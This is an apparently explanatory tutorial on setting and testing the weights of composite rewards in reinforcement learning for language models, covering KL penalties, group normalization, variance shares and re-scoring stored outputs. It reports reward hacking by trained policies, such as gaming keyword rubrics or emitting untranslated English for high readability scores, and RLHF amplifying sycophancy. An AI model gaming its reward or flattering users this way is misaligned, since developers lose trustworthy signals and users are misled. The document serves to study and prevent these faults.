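# Choosing the weights of a composite reward and testing them before reinforcement learning

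## What a composite reward is and where its weights act

Developers train a large language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then usually learns to imitate worked examples of good answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Often no single score covers everything the developers want, such as an answer that is correct, follows a required format and reads well. They then compute several scores, multiply each by a constant and add the results. The sum is a composite reward, each score is a reward term, and the constants are the weights. When two terms rank a pair of answers differently, the weights determine which answer gets the higher total, and so affect what the model learns.

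### The training loop

The model in training is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ to every possible output $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over outputs drawn from the policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the common algorithms from this objective. The central step concerns the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises it fastest. This gradient equals the average of $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over outputs drawn from the policy, so it can be estimated from a sample when summing over every possible output is infeasible. Each sampled output moves the parameters towards making that output more probable,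 in proportion to its reward. In practice, developers first subtract a baseline from the reward, so that outputs with below-average rewards become less probable.

Each training step draws prompts, samples outputs, scores them and updates the policy's parameters, and the next step starts from the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a large run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question. The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that run.

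A reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and a policy under strong pressure can drift towards outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Most set-ups therefore charge for distance. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning run, and the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) enters the objective with a coefficient $\beta$:

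$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the gradient of this objective, which weights each output by $R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ instead of $R(x,y)$. If the policy has become a thousand times more likely than the reference model to write some output, the logarithm is about 6.9, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.69 from that output's reward. At 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, it would subtract only 0.007, which lets the policy move much further from the reference model. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the policy to one fixed model. Some multi-reward work omits the penalty. *Learn What's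 Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), for example, treats it as an optional addition and leaves it out of the analysis.

### Three kinds of reward term

A learned reward model is a second neural network that gives an output a numerical score. Its training data are comparisons: for one prompt, a person or another model picks the better of two outputs. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a gap in score into a probability of winning the comparison,

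$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring output, a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero and no upper or lower bound.

DeepSeek built such a model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the two answers shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with an average score gap above 1. They also kept the lengths of winning and losing answers similar across the data, since a reward model easily learns a judge's preference for long answers. Learned bias of this sort is the typical fault of reward models. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, also lists costly data, overfitting and reward hacking, in which the policy raises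 its score without getting better at what the score should measure. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, and warned that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking.

Rule-based rewards come from explicit checks. In DeepSeek's runs, code checks a final math answer against the known solution or runs a submitted program on test cases, and another rule checks that the reasoning appears between the required markers. Many such checks return 0 or 1. For example, the format check in *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on clinical decisions for hospital inpatients, returns 1 if the output matches a text pattern and 0 otherwise.

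A rule-based reward measures only what its rules check, and Wu notes that such rewards are tied to their task and transfer poorly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth*, faced a version of this problem when they trained a model to name the emotions in short video clips. Their accuracy term compares the model's list of emotion words with the annotators' list, which a policy can game by listing many words. To remove that advantage, they multiply the term by the number of correct labels divided by the number of predicted labels.

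For a rubric-based reward, a person or a model writes a list of criteria, often for a single prompt, and a grader model marks each as met or not. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a separate judge model receives the question and the answer once per criterion and returns a yes or no with a short justification. The marks are usually combined into a fraction between 0 and 1. The rules for combining them differ a good deal, and the section on weights inside a rubric covers them. The grader is the weak point, because if it marks a criterion as met when the answer merely mentions the right keyword, training will produce more answers with the keyword. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking in this setting as overfitting to brittle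 rubrics.

All three kinds can occur in one run. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan trained its model LongCat-Flash. Responses to writing prompts get a learned preference score, a rubric score and a length score, while responses to instruction-following prompts get a rule check and a rubric score. The raw preference scores can span a wide range, so the team rescales them to between 0 and 1 before adding the scores together.

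### The weighted sum

With $n$ reward terms, the composite reward is

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

Liu and colleagues publish all their weights for the emotion task. They scale each term to between 0 and 1 before weighting it, so its weight is the most it can add to the total reward, which has a maximum of 10.

| Reward term | What it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
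| Accuracy | Overlap with the annotated emotions | 4.0 |
| Evidence | Cited cues appear in the model's own list of evidence | 2.0 |
| Grounding | Listed cues resemble the annotators' descriptions | 2.0 |
| Citation | The reasoning refers to the competing hypotheses | 1.0 |
| Format | Valid structure and order of parts | 0.5 |
| Reasoning | The comparison, difference and decision parts are all present | 0.5 |

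They chose these values by a coarse grid search, trying a few widely spaced values for each weight and keeping the combination that did best on a held-out validation subset. They describe the search in one sentence and do not list the combinations they tried. Other papers give even less detail about how they chose their weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training research agents that write long reports, uses 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 each for format and citations, and 0.1 for search behaviour, and explains that the rubric carries the main signal. DeepSeek adds accuracy and format at equal weight.

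When a composite reward has no explicit coefficients, the ranges of its terms act as weights. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026), for example, adds four terms without coefficients, but correctness can reach 4.0, format 1.5 and the presence of a solution marker 1.0.

### Group normalization

Most recent work with several rewards uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which changes the composite reward once more before it reaches the policy. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and each output receives an advantage

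$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The advantage replaces the reward in the update, so outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest become less likely. In the standard form, the weights act earlier, inside each $R_i$. In an invented example of the effect, a model produces four outputs for one prompt, and each output scores 0 or 1 on two terms, accuracy and format.

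| Output | Accuracy | Format | Advantage at weights 4.0 and 0.5 | Advantage at weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1.12 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +0.87 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.87 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.41 |

Under the first weighting, training makes the correct but malformed output B more likely, almost as strongly as the flawless A. Equal weights make B and C neither more nor less likely. Doubling both weights would not change either column, because the standard deviation would double along with the rewards. So only the ratios between weights matter under group normalization. The penalized objective shown earlier does not normalize the reward, so there doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

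Now suppose the prompt is so hard that all four outputs are wrong, and two of them are well formed. At weights 4.0 and 0.5, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The format term decides the whole update on this prompt, and would do the same at a weight of 0.01. So the coefficient in the formula (the nominal weight) can differ greatly from the share of the reward differences between outputs that the term causes (its effective influence). Bai and colleagues make the general point that when developers add raw rewards and then normalize, each term counts in proportion to its standard deviation within the group, $\sigma_k$. With written weights, each term counts in proportion to $w_k \sigma_k$ instead, and $\sigma_k$ changes from prompt to prompt and during training.

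### Judging a weighting, by training or by arithmetic

The most direct way to test a weighting is to train a model with it, but this takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on up to eight graphics processors, and each run took 4,500 steps with eight outputs per prompt. Limited compute kept them from trying reinforcement learning on a model with seven billion parameters. Their table comparing results with reward terms switched on and off has eight rows, each of which required a full reinforcement learning stage. Testing three values for each of six weights would involve 729 combinations, or somewhat fewer after removing those that differ only by a common factor. At DeepSeek's scale, a single run sampled about 5.3 million outputs, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or up to 65,536 later in the run. Wang and colleagues point out that the older method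 for training on human preferences also needs four models in memory at once.

Training runs are noisy as well as slow. Two runs with identical weights sample different outputs and produce different results, so if each weighting gets only one run, a gap of about a point between them may be chance. Developers save money by testing on a smaller model first, but the results may not carry over to the larger one. Bai and colleagues tried their method for combining rewards on a small model from the same family before using it on LongCat-Flash. On the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, the small model's score fell from 30.1 before reinforcement learning to 21.5 after it, while the large model's score rose from 70.6 to 89.0. They call the small-scale results encouraging and do not comment on the reversal. This is only one comparison, and their method is not simply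 a change of weights, but a developer who relied on the small run would have expected the large model's creative-writing score to fall.

An alternative that takes less compute is to re-score stored outputs. Developers store a fixed set of prompts and outputs and record each reward term separately for each output. To apply a new weighting, they multiply each term by its weight and add the results. Re-scoring 8,192 outputs under all 729 combinations takes about six million weighted sums, which a laptop finishes in seconds. Generating and grading the outputs takes more compute but happens only once. The small table above shows, without any training, that B beats C whenever accuracy weighs more than format.

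Re-scoring covers only the outputs in the store. During training, the answers of DeepSeek's model grew steadily longer, and the model began re-examining its own steps partway through a solution. Outputs stored before the run would have contained little of that behaviour, and re-scoring them with different weights could not have produced more of it. Re-scoring shows which of the model's current outputs a weighting favours, but not whether training will move the policy towards those outputs or towards new ones that score even higher.

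### A rare fault inside a good average

The mean reward is nearly useless for detecting rare faults, though both methods tempt developers to compare weightings by that figure alone. With the emotion weights, suppose the share of malformed outputs triples from 1% to 3%. Because the format weight is 0.5, this lowers the mean reward by 0.01. If mean accuracy improves by one percentage point in the same run, that adds 0.04, so the mean reward rises overall despite the extra malformed outputs. A fault that no term scores does not affect the mean at all. Developers therefore need to measure a failure rate, the share of outputs that show one named fault, separately from the reward. This takes a fair number of outputs, since at a true rate of 1%, a sample of 100 contains no failures about 37% of the time.

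A sum also lets a high score on one term offset a failure on another within a single output. Suppose one answer scores 0.3 on the rubric and 0.9 on preference, and a second scores 0.7 and 0.4. At equal weights the first scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1, though it misses most of the rubric. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues cap the preference score at the rubric score before summing whenever the rubric score is below 0.5, which cuts the first answer's total to 0.6. A rubric weight more than 1.25 times the preference weight would also reverse this pair, but it would apply to every other output too, including those that satisfy the rubric.

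When Liu and colleagues removed the format reward, the benchmark scores stayed high. They kept the reward anyway because they expected the structure of the outputs to decay over a longer run, and their accuracy scores would not have shown that decay.

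## What theory says a weight does

If training finds the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward, and the network can represent that policy, a short calculation gives the effect of a weight on any average score or failure rate. Real runs do not fully meet either condition, but the result is still a fair guide to small changes in the policy. The calculation requires only stored outputs and their scores.

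### The policy that maximizes the penalized reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that training can set the probability of every output independently. Multiply the reference model's probability for each output by $e^{R/\beta}$, then divide by the constant that makes the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

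Solving this for $R$ and substituting into the penalized objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term on the right depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds a training method on the same formula, which it takes from earlier work. $\pi^*$ is usually called an exponential tilt of the reference model. In this section $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, so a small $\beta$ means a strong tilt. Several papers instead use $\beta$ for the strength of the tilt, which is the inverse of the penalty coefficient.

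With several reward terms, the exponent becomes $\sum_k w_k r_k/\beta$, as in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Each term multiplies the odds between two outputs by its own factor. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and two outputs differ by 1 on a term with weight 0.1, that term multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e$, about 2.7. With a weight of 0.5, the factor is about 148.

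The second equation also implies that an unfinished run's objective falls short of the maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. At DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 from $\pi^*$ would fall only 0.01 short. A run can therefore nearly maximize the objective while its policy remains far from $\pi^*$. When the penalty is this small, the formula is more reliable for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

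### The effect of a weight as a covariance

Let $f$ be anything measurable on an output, such as its length, one of the reward terms, or a marker that is 1 if the output has a certain fault and 0 if not. Its expected value under the optimal policy is a ratio of two sums:

$$\mathbb{E}_w[f] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta} f(x,y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}$$

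Differentiating $e^{R/\beta}$ with respect to $w_k$ brings down a factor $r_k/\beta$, and the quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_w[f]}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_w[f\,r_k] - \mathbb{E}_w[f]\,\mathbb{E}_w[r_k]}{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w(f, r_k)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is positive when outputs with an above-average $r_k$ also tend to have an above-average $f$. Raising $w_k$ makes outputs that score well on term $k$ more likely, along with any other traits those outputs share, including traits that no reward term measures. When all weights are zero, the optimal policy is the reference model, so a sample of its outputs is enough to estimate the covariance and predict whether a small weight will raise or lower $f$. When weights are already in use, the covariance must be estimated from outputs of the policy they produce.

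If $f$ is the term $r_k$ itself, the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so raising only that term's weight never lowers its expected score. The formula is also symmetric, so an extra unit of weight on format changes expected accuracy by as much as an extra unit on accuracy changes the expected format score.

For a failure rate $p$, the covariance reduces to a difference between two averages:

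$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial w_k} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\Big(\text{mean } r_k \text{ of faulty outputs} - \text{mean } r_k \text{ of the others}\Big)$$

Suppose 2% of outputs cite a source that does not exist, and a preference model scores these outputs 0.2 higher on average than the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, the derivative of the failure rate with respect to the preference weight is about 0.04, so adding 0.1 to the weight raises the failure rate from 2% to roughly 2.4%. Because the derivative is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate, the rate of a very rare fault barely changes at first. If a fault is missing from the stored outputs, its estimated derivative is zero, even if the reward is much higher for outputs that contain it.

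These covariances are defined within a single prompt, and pooling outputs from different prompts can reverse their sign. For example, long answers may be common on hard prompts, where every answer scores low, so that length and score correlate negatively across the whole store. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones training compares, longer answers may still score higher. Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HarnessMDP* that such reversals can occur when stored runs of language-model agents are reweighted by how well each run did relative to others on the same task. The safe procedure is to compute the covariance within each prompt and then average over prompts.

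#### Large changes

A derivative describes a small change. For a change of any size, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version, again for each prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(f,\,e^{R/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

As the tilt grows, the exponential gives the highest-scoring outputs more influence, which can reverse its effect on the failure rate. Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty. Every sound output has reward 0.3, while nine in ten faulty ones have reward 0 and the tenth has reward 1. The faulty outputs score lower on average, 0.1 against 0.3, and at $\beta = 1$ the failure rate falls from 10% to 8.8%. At $\beta = 0.2$ it rises to 28%, because the exponential now strongly favors the few faulty outputs with reward 1. Multiplying all the weights by five at $\beta =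 1$ would have the same result. Comparing mean rewards is therefore not enough to predict whether the failure rate will fall, and developers should also look at the best-scoring faulty outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that a KL penalty does not protect against a reward whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

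Shapira and colleagues tested the sign of the effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt that stated such a belief, they produced 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers per prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

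Picking the best of several samples does not train a model, so this result supports the arithmetic more than a forecast about training. The paper also reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting point. Counting the signs of the gaps would not have predicted that, since most prompts favoured correction. Forecasting the average also requires the size of each gap and how often the model agrees to begin with.

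#### Unfinished training and shared parameters

Exact optimization matters less early in a run, when the policy has moved only a little, because the early drift depends on the same covariances as the final optimum. If one small update changes each output's probability by a fraction proportional to its reward minus the average reward, then $\mathbb{E}[f]$ changes by the step size times $\mathrm{Cov}(f, R)$, which equals $\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_k)$. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a similar result for the choice of a single next token.

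Both versions still treat each output's probability as separately adjustable. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes bulleted lists more likely on one prompt will make them more likely on others, including prompts where lists don't affect the reward. A covariance computed prompt by prompt does not capture this effect.

### Nominal weight and effective influence

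The variance of the composite reward splits exactly into one part per term, because $\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)$. Dividing by the total gives each term's variance share:

$$s_k = \frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The shares sum to 1 and quantify effective influence. Calculating them takes only arithmetic on the outputs to one prompt and requires no assumptions about training.

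When the terms are uncorrelated, each term's share of the variance in the composite reward is proportional to $w_k^2\sigma_k^2$, where $w_k$ is its weight and $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation. Suppose a format check has weight 1.0 and fails on one output in 400, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.05. A preference score has weight 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The format check accounts for 10% of the variance and the preference score for 90%, even though the format check's weight is more than three times as large.

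*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for GRPO. In a very large group, a term's correlation with the advantage is $\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)$ divided by the product of the standard deviations of $r_k$ and $R$. In the paper's toy case, two independent terms have equal coefficients and standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, and their shares of the variance of $R$ are 4% and 96%.

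Their translation runs show a similar imbalance. They trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with the unweighted sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. In their training curves, readability has the larger standard deviation throughout. Plain GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. One output was a simple English sentence with no Japanese, and it scored 0.99 for readability. When they divided each score by its standard deviation within the group before adding, accuracy no longer fell on any of the three models. GDPO, covered in the section on training runs, also normalizes each score separately.

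A large share of the variance does not always mean useful influence, because noise in a score adds to its variance. Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 possible actions and three reward terms, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. All three terms favoured the same action on average, but GRPO still learned slowly, presumably because the noise in the first term obscured the more precise information in the third. A grader that gives inconsistent marks to the same output would do similar harm, so it is worth grading a sample of outputs twice before relying on variance shares.

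#### Correlated terms

Two terms that measure nearly the same quality count it twice. If three terms have equal weights and equal spread, and the first two have a correlation of 0.9 while the third is uncorrelated with both, the first two each have a 40% share of the influence and the third has 21%. The quality measured by the first two therefore receives about four fifths of the influence, whereas it would have received half if only one term measured it.

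Developers sometimes build in such overlap on purpose. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) train code-writing models with separate rewards for valid syntax (0.05), compiling (0.05), running without errors (0.25) and passing every test (0.60). Each stage requires the one before it, so the four terms together put 0.95 of a total weight of 1.5 on whether the program works. The early stages give partial credit to programs that fail the tests.

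Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Disagree*, reduce unwanted overlap by choosing new weights for every group to minimize the variance of the weighted sum of the standardized terms. On the three terms above, this rule would give weights of about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49, which comes close to counting the shared quality once. The drawback is that the correlations in each group, rather than the developer, determine the trade-off.

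Negative correlation can make a share negative. If two terms have equal spread, a correlation of −0.5, and weights of 1 and 0.3, the second term's share is about −8%. Outputs with a high composite reward then have below-average scores on the second term, so training on this reward would at first lower the second score despite its positive weight. The earlier result that a higher weight never lowers its own term still holds. Raising the second weight from 0.3 to 0.4 would slow the decline, and the second score would begin to rise only if the weight were above 0.5.

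#### Constant terms

A term that is the same for every output to a prompt has zero covariance with everything, so its weight has no effect on that prompt. In the tilt, the term contributes the same factor to the numerator and $Z(x)$, and the factor cancels. The term also cancels during training, because a quantity that does not vary with the output adds nothing to the expected gradient, as Shen and colleagues show.

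This limits how well a penalty can act on a rare fault. If 1% of outputs have the fault and each group has 16 outputs, about 85% of groups contain no faulty output. The penalty is constant in those groups, so raising its weight from 1 to 100 would change nothing. Conversely, when the other terms are tied, group normalization makes a trivial difference in one term decide the whole update, as described earlier. Li and colleagues guard against this by dropping any term whose standard deviation within the group is below a threshold.

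### Ratios of weights under group normalization

Under group normalization, only the ratios between weights matter, so a composite reward with $n$ terms has $n-1$ weights to choose. In practice, scaling all the weights by the same factor still has a slight effect, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the strength of the tilt from prompt to prompt. If the objective keeps a KL penalty, training now maximizes roughly $R/\sigma_R(x)$ minus that penalty, where $\sigma_R(x)$ is the standard deviation of the composite reward on that prompt, so the effective penalty coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma_R(x)$. Reward differences of hundredths of a point on one prompt can then tilt the policy as strongly as differences of whole points on another. The variance shares within a prompt do not change,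 because every output's reward is divided by the same number.

Weights have different effects under other forms of normalization. Ichihara and colleagues standardize each term separately, which cancels any weight applied beforehand, so developers who want unequal weights must apply them afterwards. Hu and colleagues divide the summed reward by a figure computed from the correlations between terms. This figure does not grow with the weights, so doubling every weight doubles the advantages. In their example with four outputs and three rewards, the third reward has a variance share of 93% before and after their correction, which changes only the size of the update.

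The ratios between the weights are also all that matters when $\beta$ is not fixed. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Doubling all the weights would then double $\beta$ and leave the policy unchanged.

### Estimating larger changes from stored outputs

The exact formula for large changes suggests a way to estimate them without training. Give each stored output $y_i$ from the reference model the importance weight $u_i = e^{R(x,y_i)/\beta}$, and take the weighted average:

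$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] \approx \frac{\sum_i u_i f(x,y_i)}{\sum_i u_i}$$

A new set of reward weights changes only the $u_i$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses this method with 8,192 stored responses per prompt to compute the expected reward and the KL divergence of the tilted policy at many values of $\beta$.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a few outputs carry most of the weight. A standard check is the effective sample size,

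$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i u_i\big)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

which equals the number of stored outputs when all the $u_i$ are equal and falls to 1 when a single output has all the weight. If the composite reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the expected fraction that remains is about $e^{-(s/\beta)^2}$, and the KL divergence is $(s/\beta)^2/2$.

| $s/\beta$ | KL from the reference model | Effective sample size out of 8,192 |
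|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 6,380 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3,014 |
| 2 | 2 | 150 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 |

In the third row, a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs is represented by the equivalent of one or two examples, too few to estimate a rate. The decline is steep because the tilted policy moves into the tail of the stored distribution. In the last row, its average reward is three standard deviations above the reference model's, and only about 11 of the 8,192 stored outputs score that high. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves, without assuming a normal distribution, that the KL divergence never shrinks as the tilt gets stronger, and that it grows faster when the score has a larger variance.

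A store of 8,192 outputs may well be 512 prompts with 16 outputs each, and then the limit comes sooner. At $s/\beta = 2$, most of the weight on each prompt falls on its few best outputs. Even the best of 16 averages only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the true tilted policy would average 2, so the estimate is too low on every term that the reward favours. Adding more prompts reduces the noise in the average but does not remove this bias.

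A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the calculation uses only the stored outputs. If one output in 100,000 has an enormous reward, the stored outputs probably do not include it, and the effective sample size will still look high.

### Which compromises a weighted sum can reach

A developer may also want to know whether every worthwhile compromise between the reward terms can be reached by some choice of weights. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves one term's average without lowering another's. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal policy, but a Pareto-optimal policy may not maximize any such sum.

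*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains the failure geometrically. The paper treats it as well known that weighted sums find points on every part of the Pareto curve only when the curve is convex. With two terms, each choice of weights sets the slope of a straight line, and the optimum is where that line last touches the set of possible scores as it moves outwards. The line never touches a point in a dent of the boundary last, so no choice of weights makes that point the optimum.

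Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and tone. None is better than another on both terms. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the balanced third answer always totals 0.45, while the better of the other two totals at least 0.5, so no weighting makes the third answer best. If it had scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have had the highest total for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

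A language model, however, can vary its answers. A policy that gives the first answer half the time and the second answer the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced answer on both terms, so mixing the two fills in the dent. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that in the standard models of multi-objective reinforcement learning, the best compromises lie on the boundary of a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly reports, citing earlier work by Lu and colleagues, that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random. It also gives a counterexample for policies that always choose the same action.

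This result concerns averages, which can hide failures. In the example, the mixed policy has better averages, but each of its answers scores zero on either accuracy or tone. If any answer below 0.3 on either term counts as a failure, the mixed policy always fails and the balanced answer never does. Replacing the sum with another function of the two averages may not help. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that for any function that strictly rewards improvement on each average, the optimum is still a mixture of at most as many fixed policies as there are objectives. To favour the balanced answer, the developer has to either change how each output is scored before averaging, as Bai and colleagues do by capping the preference score, or add a term for failures. A limit on the failure rate also adds such a term, because its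 multiplier acts as a weight on failures.

Even where weights can reach every compromise, they can be a poor way to control the policy. Qiu and colleagues also make this point about random policies. At $w = 0.5$, the first answer, the second answer and every mixture of them have the same total, but at 0.51 the first answer is the only optimum. The KL penalty smooths this jump. If the reference model gives the first two answers equally often, at $\beta = 0.1$ raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the first answer's share of their combined probability from 50% to 88%. At $\beta = 0.01$, raising $w$ to just 0.51 has the same effect. With a weak penalty, a developer who tries weights in steps of 0.1 could miss every intermediate policy.

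The results so far assume that the scores measure what we want. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) study the case where several easy-to-compute scores stand in for a true quality that is hard to measure, such as human judgement. They show that one output can beat another on every score and still have lower true quality. Every weighted sum with positive weights then ranks that pair wrongly, and the output with the highest true quality may not be among the Pareto-optimal ones. The gain in true quality from a tilt is again a covariance, this time between the true quality and the importance weights, so imperfect scores can still help. However, some of the variation in true quality may be independent of every available score. No combination of those scores, weighted or otherwise, can recover that part, and reducing it requires a more informative score.

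## Scoring a fixed set of outputs under many weightings

Re-scoring takes seconds, so most of the work is collecting the outputs, labelling their faults and reading the ones whose rank changes.

### Collecting and labelling the outputs

Developers start with prompts like those they will train on and have the current model write several outputs for each, at the sampling temperature planned for training. They need several because training compares outputs for the same prompt with one another. Four outputs give six pairs to compare, and sixteen give 120. For a run with group normalization, the planned group size is a sensible number of outputs, since the spread of scores within each prompt will then resemble the spread during training.

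Such a sample may contain very few rare faults, so it helps to add outputs that are known to be bad. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's book about training on one or a few graphics processors. It recommends testing a reward on hand-built good, bad and near-miss cases before training, because on the loss curve a bug in the reward looks just like a failure to learn. A developer can easily make a near-miss by editing a sound output, for example by replacing one real citation with an invented one, or by changing the final number and leaving the reasoning alone. The two versions have almost the same length and tone, so the difference between their scores on each term is due to the fault.

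The added outputs need to be flagged because their share of the set doesn't reflect how often the model would produce them. They can be used to compare ranks, but not to calculate failure rates or variance shares, or to estimate what the tilted policy would do.

Each record should hold the full text and every term's raw score, before any scaling or cap. Verma also stores version numbers for the reward code and for the parser that extracts the answer. Saving the text lets a developer run a corrected check on old outputs without generating them again. Before changing any weight, it is worth recomputing the total reward under the current weights and comparing it with the total from the training code. If the two differ, the record is missing something, perhaps a penalty or a cap.

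The failure label must come from outside the reward. Suppose the fault is an unsupported claim, and the rule-based term only checks that each paragraph contains a citation. If developers use that rule as the label, a higher rule weight will always seem to reduce failures, because raising a term's weight never lowers that term's expected score under the optimal policy. An output that cites an irrelevant source would pass the rule and so not be counted as a failure. A person or a separately written check should label the outputs without using their scores. If there are too many outputs to label, those that rank first under at least one weighting should be labeled before the rest.

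### Changing the weights

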